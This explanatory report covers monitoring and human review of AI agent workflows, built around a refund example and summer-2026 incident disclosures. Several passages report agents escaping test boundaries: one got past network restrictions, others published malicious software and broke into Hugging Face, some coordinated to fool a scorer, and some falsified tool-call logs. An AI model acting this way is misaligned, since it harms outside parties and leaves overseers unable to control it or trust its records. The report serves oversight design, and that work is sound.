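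Nine of those 10 runs were by Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 in total. This 21% rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance of misbehaviour. The runs weren't independent, because one agent had left public messages that later agents found and used. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, as is normal in such tests. Some prompts contained an error that made the task look impossible within its limits, although agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

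Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains why tests of agents are prone to this. Unlike ordinary software, an agent can change its strategy when it fails a test. It can try another tool, write a new program or look for help elsewhere, so a difficult test leads it to search for any route to the goal. Testers may also switch off safeguards to see what the agent does without them. Lu therefore recommends an inner boundary, within which testers can relax the safeguards, and an outer boundary that has to hold whatever the agent does.

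The outer boundary can be simple. A network rule can block the public internet regardless of what the agent plans, and checking that the rule works is far easier than predicting what the agent will try. Lu assigns such checks to an independent verifier, a program or person outside the agent's reach. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet connection before the tests began might have prevented the incidents at Irregular. But a verifier can only check conditions that someone has thought to include.

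For actions that need judgement, Lu proposes having several supervisors with different expertise assess each action before the harness executes it. One might check whether the agent has permission, and another what the action would do to other systems. They can still agree on the wrong answer if they all rely on the same false information, such as a note that the test has no internet access.

Lu also wants monitoring that collects evidence without passing any of it to the agent, because the agent might change its behaviour if it saw the evidence. This monitoring takes more storage and more of the reviewers' time than ordinary logging. AISI had no monitoring designed for its exercise. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert on 28 July.

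Stopping a test also takes planning. An agent may have scheduled jobs, started other programs or given work to other agents, and these can continue after it stops. In what Lu calls coordinated shutdown, the test environment records everything an agent starts so that a controller can cancel all of it and withdraw the agent's access. No shutdown procedure can undo effects outside the boundary. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert but then had to work with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

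To test the refund workflow, the shop could use invented customers, an email tool that delivers only to the tester's mailbox, and a payment service that records payments without making them. The test tools have to fail in the same ways as the real ones. If the test payment service always confirms immediately, the red team will never discover the double refund, so the tester should make some confirmations time out.

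### Choosing the repair

A useful finding records the whole attack path: what the attacker controlled, which permissions the workflow had, which safeguards were on, how many attempts the attack needed and what effect it had. A report that "a customer's ticket caused a payment on another customer's order" directs the team to the permission that allowed the payment, while "the model obeyed an injected instruction" omits most of these details and suggests retraining the model.

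Suppose training cuts the success rate of that attack from 5% to 1%. An attacker who sends 100 tickets still has a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. If the harness allows payments only on orders belonging to the customer who sent the ticket, the attack fails even when the model obeys the instruction, and the rule still works after the model is replaced.

The disclosures from the summer of 2026 mostly follow this pattern. Anthropic judged its incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure, and most of its remedies concern test environments, monitoring and suppliers. AISI is restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that its tasks can be solved in the intended way.

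But Anthropic also plans more training to address the behaviour of Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to publish a malicious software package after reasoning that this would be wrong if the internet were real. Another model stopped by itself once it recognised that a target was real. The difference suggests that the model's judgement mattered too, though Anthropic cautions that these were isolated cases, not a controlled comparison.

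Training makes most sense when the model needs a permission for its normal work and uses it badly. A model that handles damage claims has to be able to close them, so the shop can't prevent every misreading of the manager's request by removing that permission. It could train the model to ask what "clear" means. It could also follow Leveson's principle that operators should be able to see and reverse an error before it does serious damage. For example, the harness could show the manager a list of the affected claims and keep deleted records for 30 days.

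Organisations don't have to fix every problem a red team finds, but Majumdar and colleagues want them to track each one, decide how urgent it is, and check that any repair works without causing new problems. Otherwise, they think, red-teaming is just for show. For the refund workflow, checking a repair means repeating the attack with new wordings and running legitimate claims alongside it.

Dehghantanha suggests running such tests after every change and blocking a release if UAR rises by more than two percentage points for any kind of attack. The 100 runs per kind of attack given as an example are too few for that threshold. If the true rate is 10% and the change has no effect, there is still more than a 25% chance that the measured UAR will rise by more than two points. With 1,800 runs of each version, the chance falls to about 2%.

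## Monitoring runs after deployment

A red team can try a few thousand scenarios before release. Once the workflow is in use, customers will send tickets the team didn't anticipate, suppliers will change their services, and staff will rewrite the refund policy. Continuous monitoring looks for failures that appear only then.

Teams that monitor a single model mostly track input drift and output quality. Input drift is a change in what users send compared with the prompts used to test the model. For example, the shop may get many more questions about gifts after Christmas. To estimate output quality, the team scores a sample of answers. Both measures remain useful in a workflow, but the shop could get the same mix of tickets as last month and send excellent messages while paying some customers twice. To notice the double payments, it has to record what happens elsewhere in the workflow.

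| Measurement point | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether a change in behaviour began with a new model | Changes to prompts, tools and policies |
| Retrieved sources | Which refund policy the model received | Whether the model followed it, and what the search failed to find |
| Tool-call arguments | A request for $420 instead of $240 | Whether the tool did what the model asked |
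| Tool results | Timeouts, errors and another customer's order | A wrong result that looks normal |
| Permission decisions | Payments that the harness blocked, including attempts that did no damage | Harmful actions that the rules allow |
| Approvals | Who approved a payment, what they saw and how long they took | Whether they read it |
| Final state | A customer who received $480 | Whether the shop owed the money, and where the fault lies |
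| Later consequences | A reversed refund or a second complaint | Harm that nobody reports, and any chance to prevent the loss |

Permission decisions can give an early warning. If the harness normally blocks five payments a day and suddenly blocks fifty, something has changed, even if the shop hasn't lost money. Later consequences are better evidence of harm, but they appear slowly and unevenly, because a customer who receives nothing will write again while one who receives $480 by mistake may not report it.

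*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and for steps that fail repeatedly, because such problems often don't show in the final output. It also recommends that specialists read a regular sample of runs.

### Linking the steps of a run

These records are hard to use unless someone can tell which ones come from the same run. The usual solution is a trace identifier, a unique code that the harness creates when a run begins and attaches to every record of that run. The record of a single operation, such as a database query, is called a span. Each span has its own identifier, a start and end time, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that caused it. Software engineers developed this scheme for websites where one click can start work in dozens of services. According to *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework*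 (2026), products such as LangSmith apply the same scheme to language models.

The double refund might leave this trace.

| Span | Parent | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Run begins, with the versions of the model, prompt and tools |
| 2 | 1 | Order lookup returns $240 |
| 3 | 1 | Policy search returns the current policy |
| 4 | 1 | Model requests a payment of $240 |
| 5 | 4 | Clerk approves after 8 seconds |
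| 6 | 4 | First payment attempt times out |
| 7 | 4 | Second payment attempt succeeds |
| 8 | 1 | Model writes to the customer |

Spans 6 and 7 have the same parent, so a program can detect that one request led to two attempts. It can't detect that the first attempt went through, because the confirmation never arrived. To make that detectable, the harness has to send the trace identifier to the payment service, which stores it with each payment. A search of the ledger for that identifier then finds two payments of $240.

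Some outside services don't store the shop's identifier, so the shop has to match records by order number, amount and time. This becomes unreliable when a customer has two similar claims open. The shop faces the same problem when a complaint arrives by telephone three days later.

### Changes without new weights

A workflow's behavior can change even when the model's weights don't. Suppose a payment tool's supplier changes it to read amounts in cents, but nobody updates the model's description of the tool. The model still requests 240 to pay a customer $240, and the customer gets $2.40. A new prompt, a revised policy or a wider permission can change the outcome just as suddenly.

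The harness should therefore record the version of each of these parts, along with the model's, at the start of every run. If all the short payments began with version 7 of the payment tool, the team can start by checking what changed in that version. If the harness had recorded only the model version, the team couldn't have linked the fault to the tool from the records. When several parts change on the same day, the team can't tell from the records which one was responsible, which is a reason to release changes one at a time.

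A gradual decline is harder to find. Suppose the shop has to reverse 20 of 1,000 refunds under the old prompt and 30 of 1,000 under the new one. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the team can't conclude much. If the counts were instead 200 of 10,000 and 300 of 10,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A busy shop may get that many refunds in a day, but the reversals can take weeks to come in.

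### From single actions to whole runs

A harness that checks each payment against a limit judges actions one at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company stopped relying on such checks for a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was allowing limited internal use of it.

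In one test on a public benchmark, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results to GitHub. OpenAI's network restrictions should have stopped it, but it kept trying for an hour and got past them. Earlier models had given up when blocked. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and built on it in their own entries.

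In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use after incidents like these and added four safeguards before restoring it:

- new evaluations based on the failures it had seen
- further training, including practice at remembering instructions during long runs
- a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user
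- better tools for users to inspect a run and see when the monitor had intervened

The user can let the run continue if the alarm was false, so a pause causes fairly little disruption when somebody is available to respond. But this also leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished.

To test the monitoring system, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that the ones they missed were all low severity.

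This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no counts or false-alarm rate. It also acknowledges that the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same action again, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructions were imperfect. A replay without a bad action could therefore be luck. The test also covered only known failures, the easiest case for safeguards that OpenAI built in response to them.

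The severity ratings are debatable too. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out and did nothing. A company would call this minor if it rated severity by the result, but might not if it rated severity by what the model attempted.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. When it published its account, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards for several weeks and was still adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

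### Reading a run while it happens

A program can check a run against fixed rules. *Cadence* (2026) describes one such monitor, LivePlan, which represents a coding agent's actions as a graph and looks for loops or skipped phases of work. When it finds a severe problem, it blocks the next action and gets advice for the agent from a language model. For a minor problem, it waits until the step ends and then adds the advice to the run. The rules depend on the actions available to the agent, so someone has to adapt them for each new agent.

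A language model can read almost any run without such adaptation, but it makes the mistakes already described for model judges. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) adds that if the same model finds a problem and suggests the correction, a wrong diagnosis will probably produce wrong advice. A written list of criteria helps, but the model still has to apply it correctly and consistently. The paper instead uses fixed algorithms to detect when an agent is going off course, and checks each action before the agent takes it.

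Reading whole runs also becomes expensive as they get longer. If a run has $n$ steps of $t$ tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything after every step processes

$$t\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{t\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 100 steps of 2,000 tokens, that comes to about 10 million tokens to check a run that contains only 200,000. A monitor that reads the run after every tenth step needs 1.1 million. Storing the results of earlier reading reduces both costs, but many monitors still inspect runs only at intervals, as *Cadence* reports.

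Inspecting a run at intervals suits a coding agent whose changes a programmer can undo. It would be useless for the refund run, which has four steps and would end before the first inspection. A payment needs a check before the harness executes it, even if the monitor rarely inspects the other steps.

### Comparing runs with one another

A monitor that reads each run in full can still miss a problem that involves several runs. Suppose 40 customers each claim $95 for a broken lamp, just below the amount that needs a clerk's approval. Each claim has a photograph and a valid order, so each run looks fine. If all 40 claims contain the same photograph, the shop has probably lost $3,800 to fraud, and it can discover this only by comparing the runs.

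Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test rather than running in a deployed workflow, but the incident shows what a monitor of deployed agents would have to find. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what they did. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

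OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had created and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

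A monitor reading one run at a time would probably have flagged many of these agents, because they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But it would have reported them as hundreds of separate incidents. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which could look like incompetence to someone who didn't know about the group. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

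METR could see this structure because it traced messages back to the runs that wrote and read them. At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the break-in, and they mistook a recurring word for the name of a project phase. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when they had a fuller set of transcripts.

The records were also incomplete. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them. Many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and METR thinks it had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. In at least 96 transcripts, the agent had falsified the log of a tool call. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

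A company therefore needs some records that the agent can't alter. *guardscope* (2026) surveys monitors that observe agents from different positions. A gateway sits between the harness and its tools and records the traffic that passes through it. Other monitors record what programs do at the operating-system level, outside the harness. One of them, AgentSight, matches those events to the model's traffic, which could reveal a command that is missing from the harness's log. For the shop, the bank's ledger is a useful independent record because the model can't edit it.

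### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using a shared software store to pass messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

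A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the store. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the store offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Incident response leaders hadn't understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The agents set up a new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

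Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The failure to act seems more instructive, because the monitoring tools raised alarms and the responders found real problems. But the responders treated the events as separate faults, and the repairs removed one route without addressing why the agents kept looking for others. If each alert had listed earlier alerts involving the same test or the same shared service, someone might have seen the pattern.

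The connection was harder to see because many of the research runs shared a login for the software store, so nobody could tell from a log organised by login which run had done what. The shop would have the same difficulty if every clerk and every copy of the model used one account for payments.

The models also ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That may be true, but they can't detect attacks in environments where they aren't installed.

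An alert also has to reach someone quickly. The agents' break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its alerting so a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a larger retailer handles 100,000 runs a day, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the 1,089 alarms are real.

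In general, if a fraction $p$ of runs are bad, the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

When bad runs are rare, this depends far more on $f$ than on $c$.

| Monitor | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,089 | 90 | 8% |
| Catches every bad run | 1,099 | 100 | 9% |
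| Wrongly flags 0.1% of good runs instead of 1% | 190 | 90 | 47% |
| Sends its alarms to a second monitor, which keeps 90% of the real ones and clears 90% of the false ones | 181 | 81 | 45% |

The last row assumes that the second monitor doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Model judges often fail on the same runs, so the true improvement could be much smaller.

False alarms add up over the steps of a run, as they do for step-by-step judges. With twenty-step runs and independent errors, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of good steps would flag around 18,000 good runs a day. Improving the workflow also makes a larger share of the alarms false. If the retailer cuts bad runs from 100 to 10, the same run-level monitor will raise 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. Reviewers who find more than a hundred false alarms for every real one may reasonably conclude that the monitor is broken.

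The harm from a false alarm depends on what the monitor does next. If the monitor only adds the run to a list, a reviewer loses a few minutes, though a thousand such alarms can overwhelm the reviewers. If it pauses the payment, 999 customers a day wait for legitimate refunds. The retailer could use a stricter threshold for pausing a run than for listing it.

The monitor also misses ten bad runs a day. Reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs each day would find one of these bad runs about once every ten days. This sampling would do little to stop losses, but without it the retailer would have to rely on complaints to learn what its monitor misses.

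### The cost of logging, and who holds the data

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that most companies lack the infrastructure for this kind of monitoring. Their example is a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. They think storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive.

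Storage probably isn't the main difficulty for short runs. If the text of a refund run is 200 kilobytes, the retailer's 100,000 runs come to 20 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to keep. Long runs with screenshots need far more space, and analysing any run with a language model costs more than storing it. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 for each of its 1,300 or so transcripts. Many of these were millions of tokens long, and METR analysed them repeatedly, so routine monitoring would cost much less.

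Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more monitoring for the agents that can do the most harm. An agent that summarises meetings needs less than one that checks loan applications. They also point to Anthropic, which reduced the extra computing cost of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full check only on what it flagged. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with invented figures. If the light check adds 0.5% and sends 2% of the traffic to a full check that would add 23% if applied to everything, the total is

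$$0.5\% + 0.02 \times 23\% = 0.96\%$$

The full check examines only the runs that the light check flags, so it can't catch bad runs that the light check misses. If each check catches 95% of the bad runs it examines, the two together catch about 90% of all bad runs.

Network engineers save money by recording only a sample of traffic, sometimes one packet in a thousand. At that rate, the retailer would record a bad run about once every ten days. It would do better to record small, important facts about every run, such as payment amounts, versions and approvals, and sample only the bulky text.

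Keeping less text also protects privacy. A complete log of refund runs contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and copies of whatever the tools returned. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that a leak from logs needs different defences from a leak from the model or its search system. It lists employees with log access as possible attackers, and recommends separating people's duties and recording who reads what. But deleting text can make an investigation impossible, so the shop could keep full transcripts for a few weeks, until most complaints have arrived, and the short records for longer.

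The trace of a run may be split among several companies. The model's supplier has the computations inside the model, the harness vendor may have the tool calls, and the bank has the payments. Some methods predict failure from the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which a company renting the model may not be able to see. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) therefore tries to predict failures using only the parts of a run that can be observed from outside the model. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for traces, with rules on access and retention built in from the start. That would make the records easier to combine, but the companies would still have to agree to share them.

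One objection is that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted. In the refund workflow, a cap on payments is cheaper and more reliable than a monitor that looks for excessive ones. But the cap wouldn't have stopped the tool that paid $2.40 instead of $240, so the shop needs both.

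### The EU's monitoring duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 72, providers must collect, document and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements and to find out when they need correcting. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems. Each provider must also have a written monitoring plan.

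High-risk systems include those that filter job applications or mark students' work, and some that form part of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The refund workflow probably isn't one of them. The monitoring duty doesn't require anyone to read every run. It falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, which may have to get much of the data from the company using it.

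It is less clear when the monitoring duty starts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that high-risk obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. But the amended text postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the monitoring duty is in Article 72, part of Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists the duty as in force from that date for certain regulated products.

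Even on that reading, the duty probably has little practical effect yet, because the delayed sections contain both the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. Systems already on the market when those sections take effect are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most providers can reasonably plan for the 2027 and 2028 dates, but they should get legal advice before assuming they have no duty until then. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

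Providers must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. During its investigation, a provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. In a workflow, even a quick correction to a prompt could affect those findings, so the team should save the versions of the prompt, tools and policies in use before changing any of them.

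## Human reviewers as part of the workflow

Alarms and held payments usually go to a person. In the refund workflow this is the clerk, who approves or declines every payment above $100 as part of the run. RLHF also depends on human judgement, but InstructGPT's contractors were not part of the system they judged, and their rankings did not move any customer's money.

| | A contractor ranking answers | The clerk approving refunds |
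|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Judging answers is the job | Approving clears the queue, while declining means investigating or writing to the customer |
| Information | The prompt and the complete answers | Whatever the harness displays, perhaps only the model's own summary |
| Time | The answers can wait | A customer is waiting and more requests are arriving |
| Result of a mistake | One bad comparison among thousands | A customer gets the wrong amount |

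The clerk's involvement also makes it harder to learn from the outcome. If the model requests $420 and the clerk changes it to $240, the customer receives the right amount, and a judge that checks only the final state gives the model full credit. If the clerk declines a request, the shop may never find out whether it owed the money.

### Which actions wait for a person

Someone who has to approve every tool call may soon stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file.

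One remedy is to sort actions into tiers, so that people see only the ones that need them.

| Tier | Actions in the refund workflow | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Order lookup, policy search | Nothing, though the harness logs the action |
| Notify | Refunds of up to $100 to the original card | Gets a message and can cancel within an hour |
| Ask first | Larger refunds, refunds to a different card, deleting a claim | Decides before anything happens |

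The notify tier works only if the clerk can still prevent or undo the action, so the harness would have to hold small refunds for an hour instead of paying them at once. The tiers should also account for totals. Otherwise, 40 fraudulent claims of $95 for the same broken lamp would never reach the top tier.

Most actions probably don't need the top tier. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified almost a million tool calls by customers' agents and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the irreversible share could be much higher in a workflow that makes payments.

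The right threshold for asking first depends on how good the reviewer is. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is wrong, $d$ the share of wrong requests that the clerk catches, $L$ the loss from a wrong payment and $c$ the cost of a review. Review pays for itself when

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

A five-minute review by a clerk paid $24 an hour costs $2. If 2% of requests are wrong and the clerk catches half of them, review is worthwhile when a wrong payment would lose more than $200. If the clerk catches only a tenth, the threshold rises to $1,000. This calculation leaves out the cost of making customers wait and of declining refunds that customers are owed.

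### When the approved payment changes

Suppose the clerk approves a refund of $240 at 10:00, but the payment tool is down until 10:20. In the meantime, the customer sends another message, the model writes a new request for $420, and the harness pays it based on the earlier approval. The log contains a genuine approval, but it was for the $240 refund.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, trace this kind of fault to the way most systems store approvals. The reviewer clicks a button in a separate interface, but the agent's process may hold the credential for the action and be able to use it without the click. A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't record which version she approved, the path the run had taken or which policy applied.

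Their design makes the approval part of the workflow's recorded state. When the transaction for a payment begins, a program outside the model's control fixes the version of the approval policy and notes the current state of a ledger, a record that programs can add to but not change. The clerk's decision goes into the ledger with the evidence the clerk saw and a hash of the payment request. A hash is a short code computed from the request's contents, and any change to the contents produces a different code. Only one small program, the commit adapter, holds the payment credential. Before it pays, it checks four conditions:

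- the run passed through the right kind of approval gate for the path it took
- the decision was made under the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start
- the payment about to go out has the same hash as the approved one
- if an earlier decision or an automatic rule supplied the approval, its conditions for use still hold

At 10:20 the hash of the $420 request doesn't match, so the adapter blocks the payment and the clerk has to review the request again. If the clerk changes a request from $420 to $240, the ledger stores the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter will pay only $240.

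The design could also prevent the double refund. When a payment fails after the approval is in the ledger, the adapter retries with a key derived from that approval. A payment service that detects the repeated key can block a second refund, though not every service will.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the check on approval gates with 999 artificial workflow plans. Some lacked a gate, had the wrong kind, or had one that covered only some of the possible paths. The check accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The team also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 real decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the data included the approved item, the rebuilt record had the right hash.

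These tests show that the bookkeeping works, but a properly recorded approval can still be a bad decision. The researchers created the faults themselves, the public data contained no reviewers' credentials, and nobody compared the design with an approval system in use. The protection fails if the agent can get the payment credential another way, which many coding agents can do because they run with the user's access.

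The same data show the risk of skipping reviews. The researchers tried a rule that let translations of short, apparently low-risk passages skip human review. It avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but people had changed the translation in about 63% of those cases. The rule checked terminology and structure, so it missed clumsy phrasing. Before the shop lets a rule approve refunds, it could run the rule on past requests and see how often the clerk had decided otherwise.

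### How often people say yes

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

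Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that the classifier missed, so blocking every command flagged by either would have stopped 943.

Anthropic used this study to justify making its own product the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. A developer who could lose a real database might read more carefully. But the setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, which is what approval fatigue would produce.

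People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for problems. That seems plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many problems users miss. Watching also works better for code changes that a programmer can undo than for a batch of refunds, which may finish before anyone intervenes.

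### Trusting the suggestion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when the clerk approves a $420 refund because the model proposed it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the system didn't flag, such as an earlier refund on the same order.

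*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people catch errors in suggestions they believe come from an AI. In the study, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures counted.

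Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly better. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. For the shop, this suggests that a Decline button that opens a long form will lead to more approvals, both correct and mistaken.

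AI advice can sway experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before and after seeing an AI's advice. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it did make the final estimates worse.

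The pathologists had at least committed to an answer first, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the ways to reduce over-reliance. Explanations are less dependable, because they help when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase over-reliance. The harness could show the clerk the ticket, order and policy, and have the clerk enter an amount before it reveals the model's $240. This would take longer, so the shop might reserve it for large refunds and a random sample of others.

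### Measuring the reviewer

A company that relies on reviewers should measure them as it measures its monitors. Four measures are useful together.

| Measure | How the shop calculates it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of planted wrong requests that the clerk stops | Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones |
| Approval rate | Share of all requests that the clerk approves | It depends on how many requests deserve approval |
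| Time per decision | Median time between opening a request and deciding | The clerk may have been doing something else |
| Change rate | Share of reviews after which the final action differs from the model's request | Some changes make the outcome worse |

Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are wrong. A clerk who declines exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who declines 30 at random and catches about one wrong request. The shop can tell the two apart by planting errors and counting how many each clerk catches. It should also plant unusual but legitimate requests, because a clerk who declines everything would catch every planted error.

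The planted requests have to be harmless if somebody approves them. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so the dangerous command never ran. The number of planted requests also limits how precisely the shop can measure detection. If a clerk catches 40 of 50, the true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The shop would learn more by combining results across clerks and comparing the start of a shift with the end.

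The time a reviewer spends on a case is most informative when it is very short. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and their total time was barely correlated with their accuracy. In the trace of the double refund, the clerk took eight seconds, which is too short to read a ticket, an order and a policy. Two minutes would be long enough, but wouldn't show that the clerk had read them.

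### When reviewers run out of time

The larger retailer's monitor raised 1,089 alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 91 hours, which is full-time work for 13 people who each review for seven hours a day. That work yields about one real problem an hour. Two reviewers would have 46 seconds per alarm.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

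The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

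The median reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. If the shares and totals are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier review had added little, or the AI reviews caught the important faults. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and hard-to-maintain code. They see the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is a fair reading of data from one company over a fairly short period.

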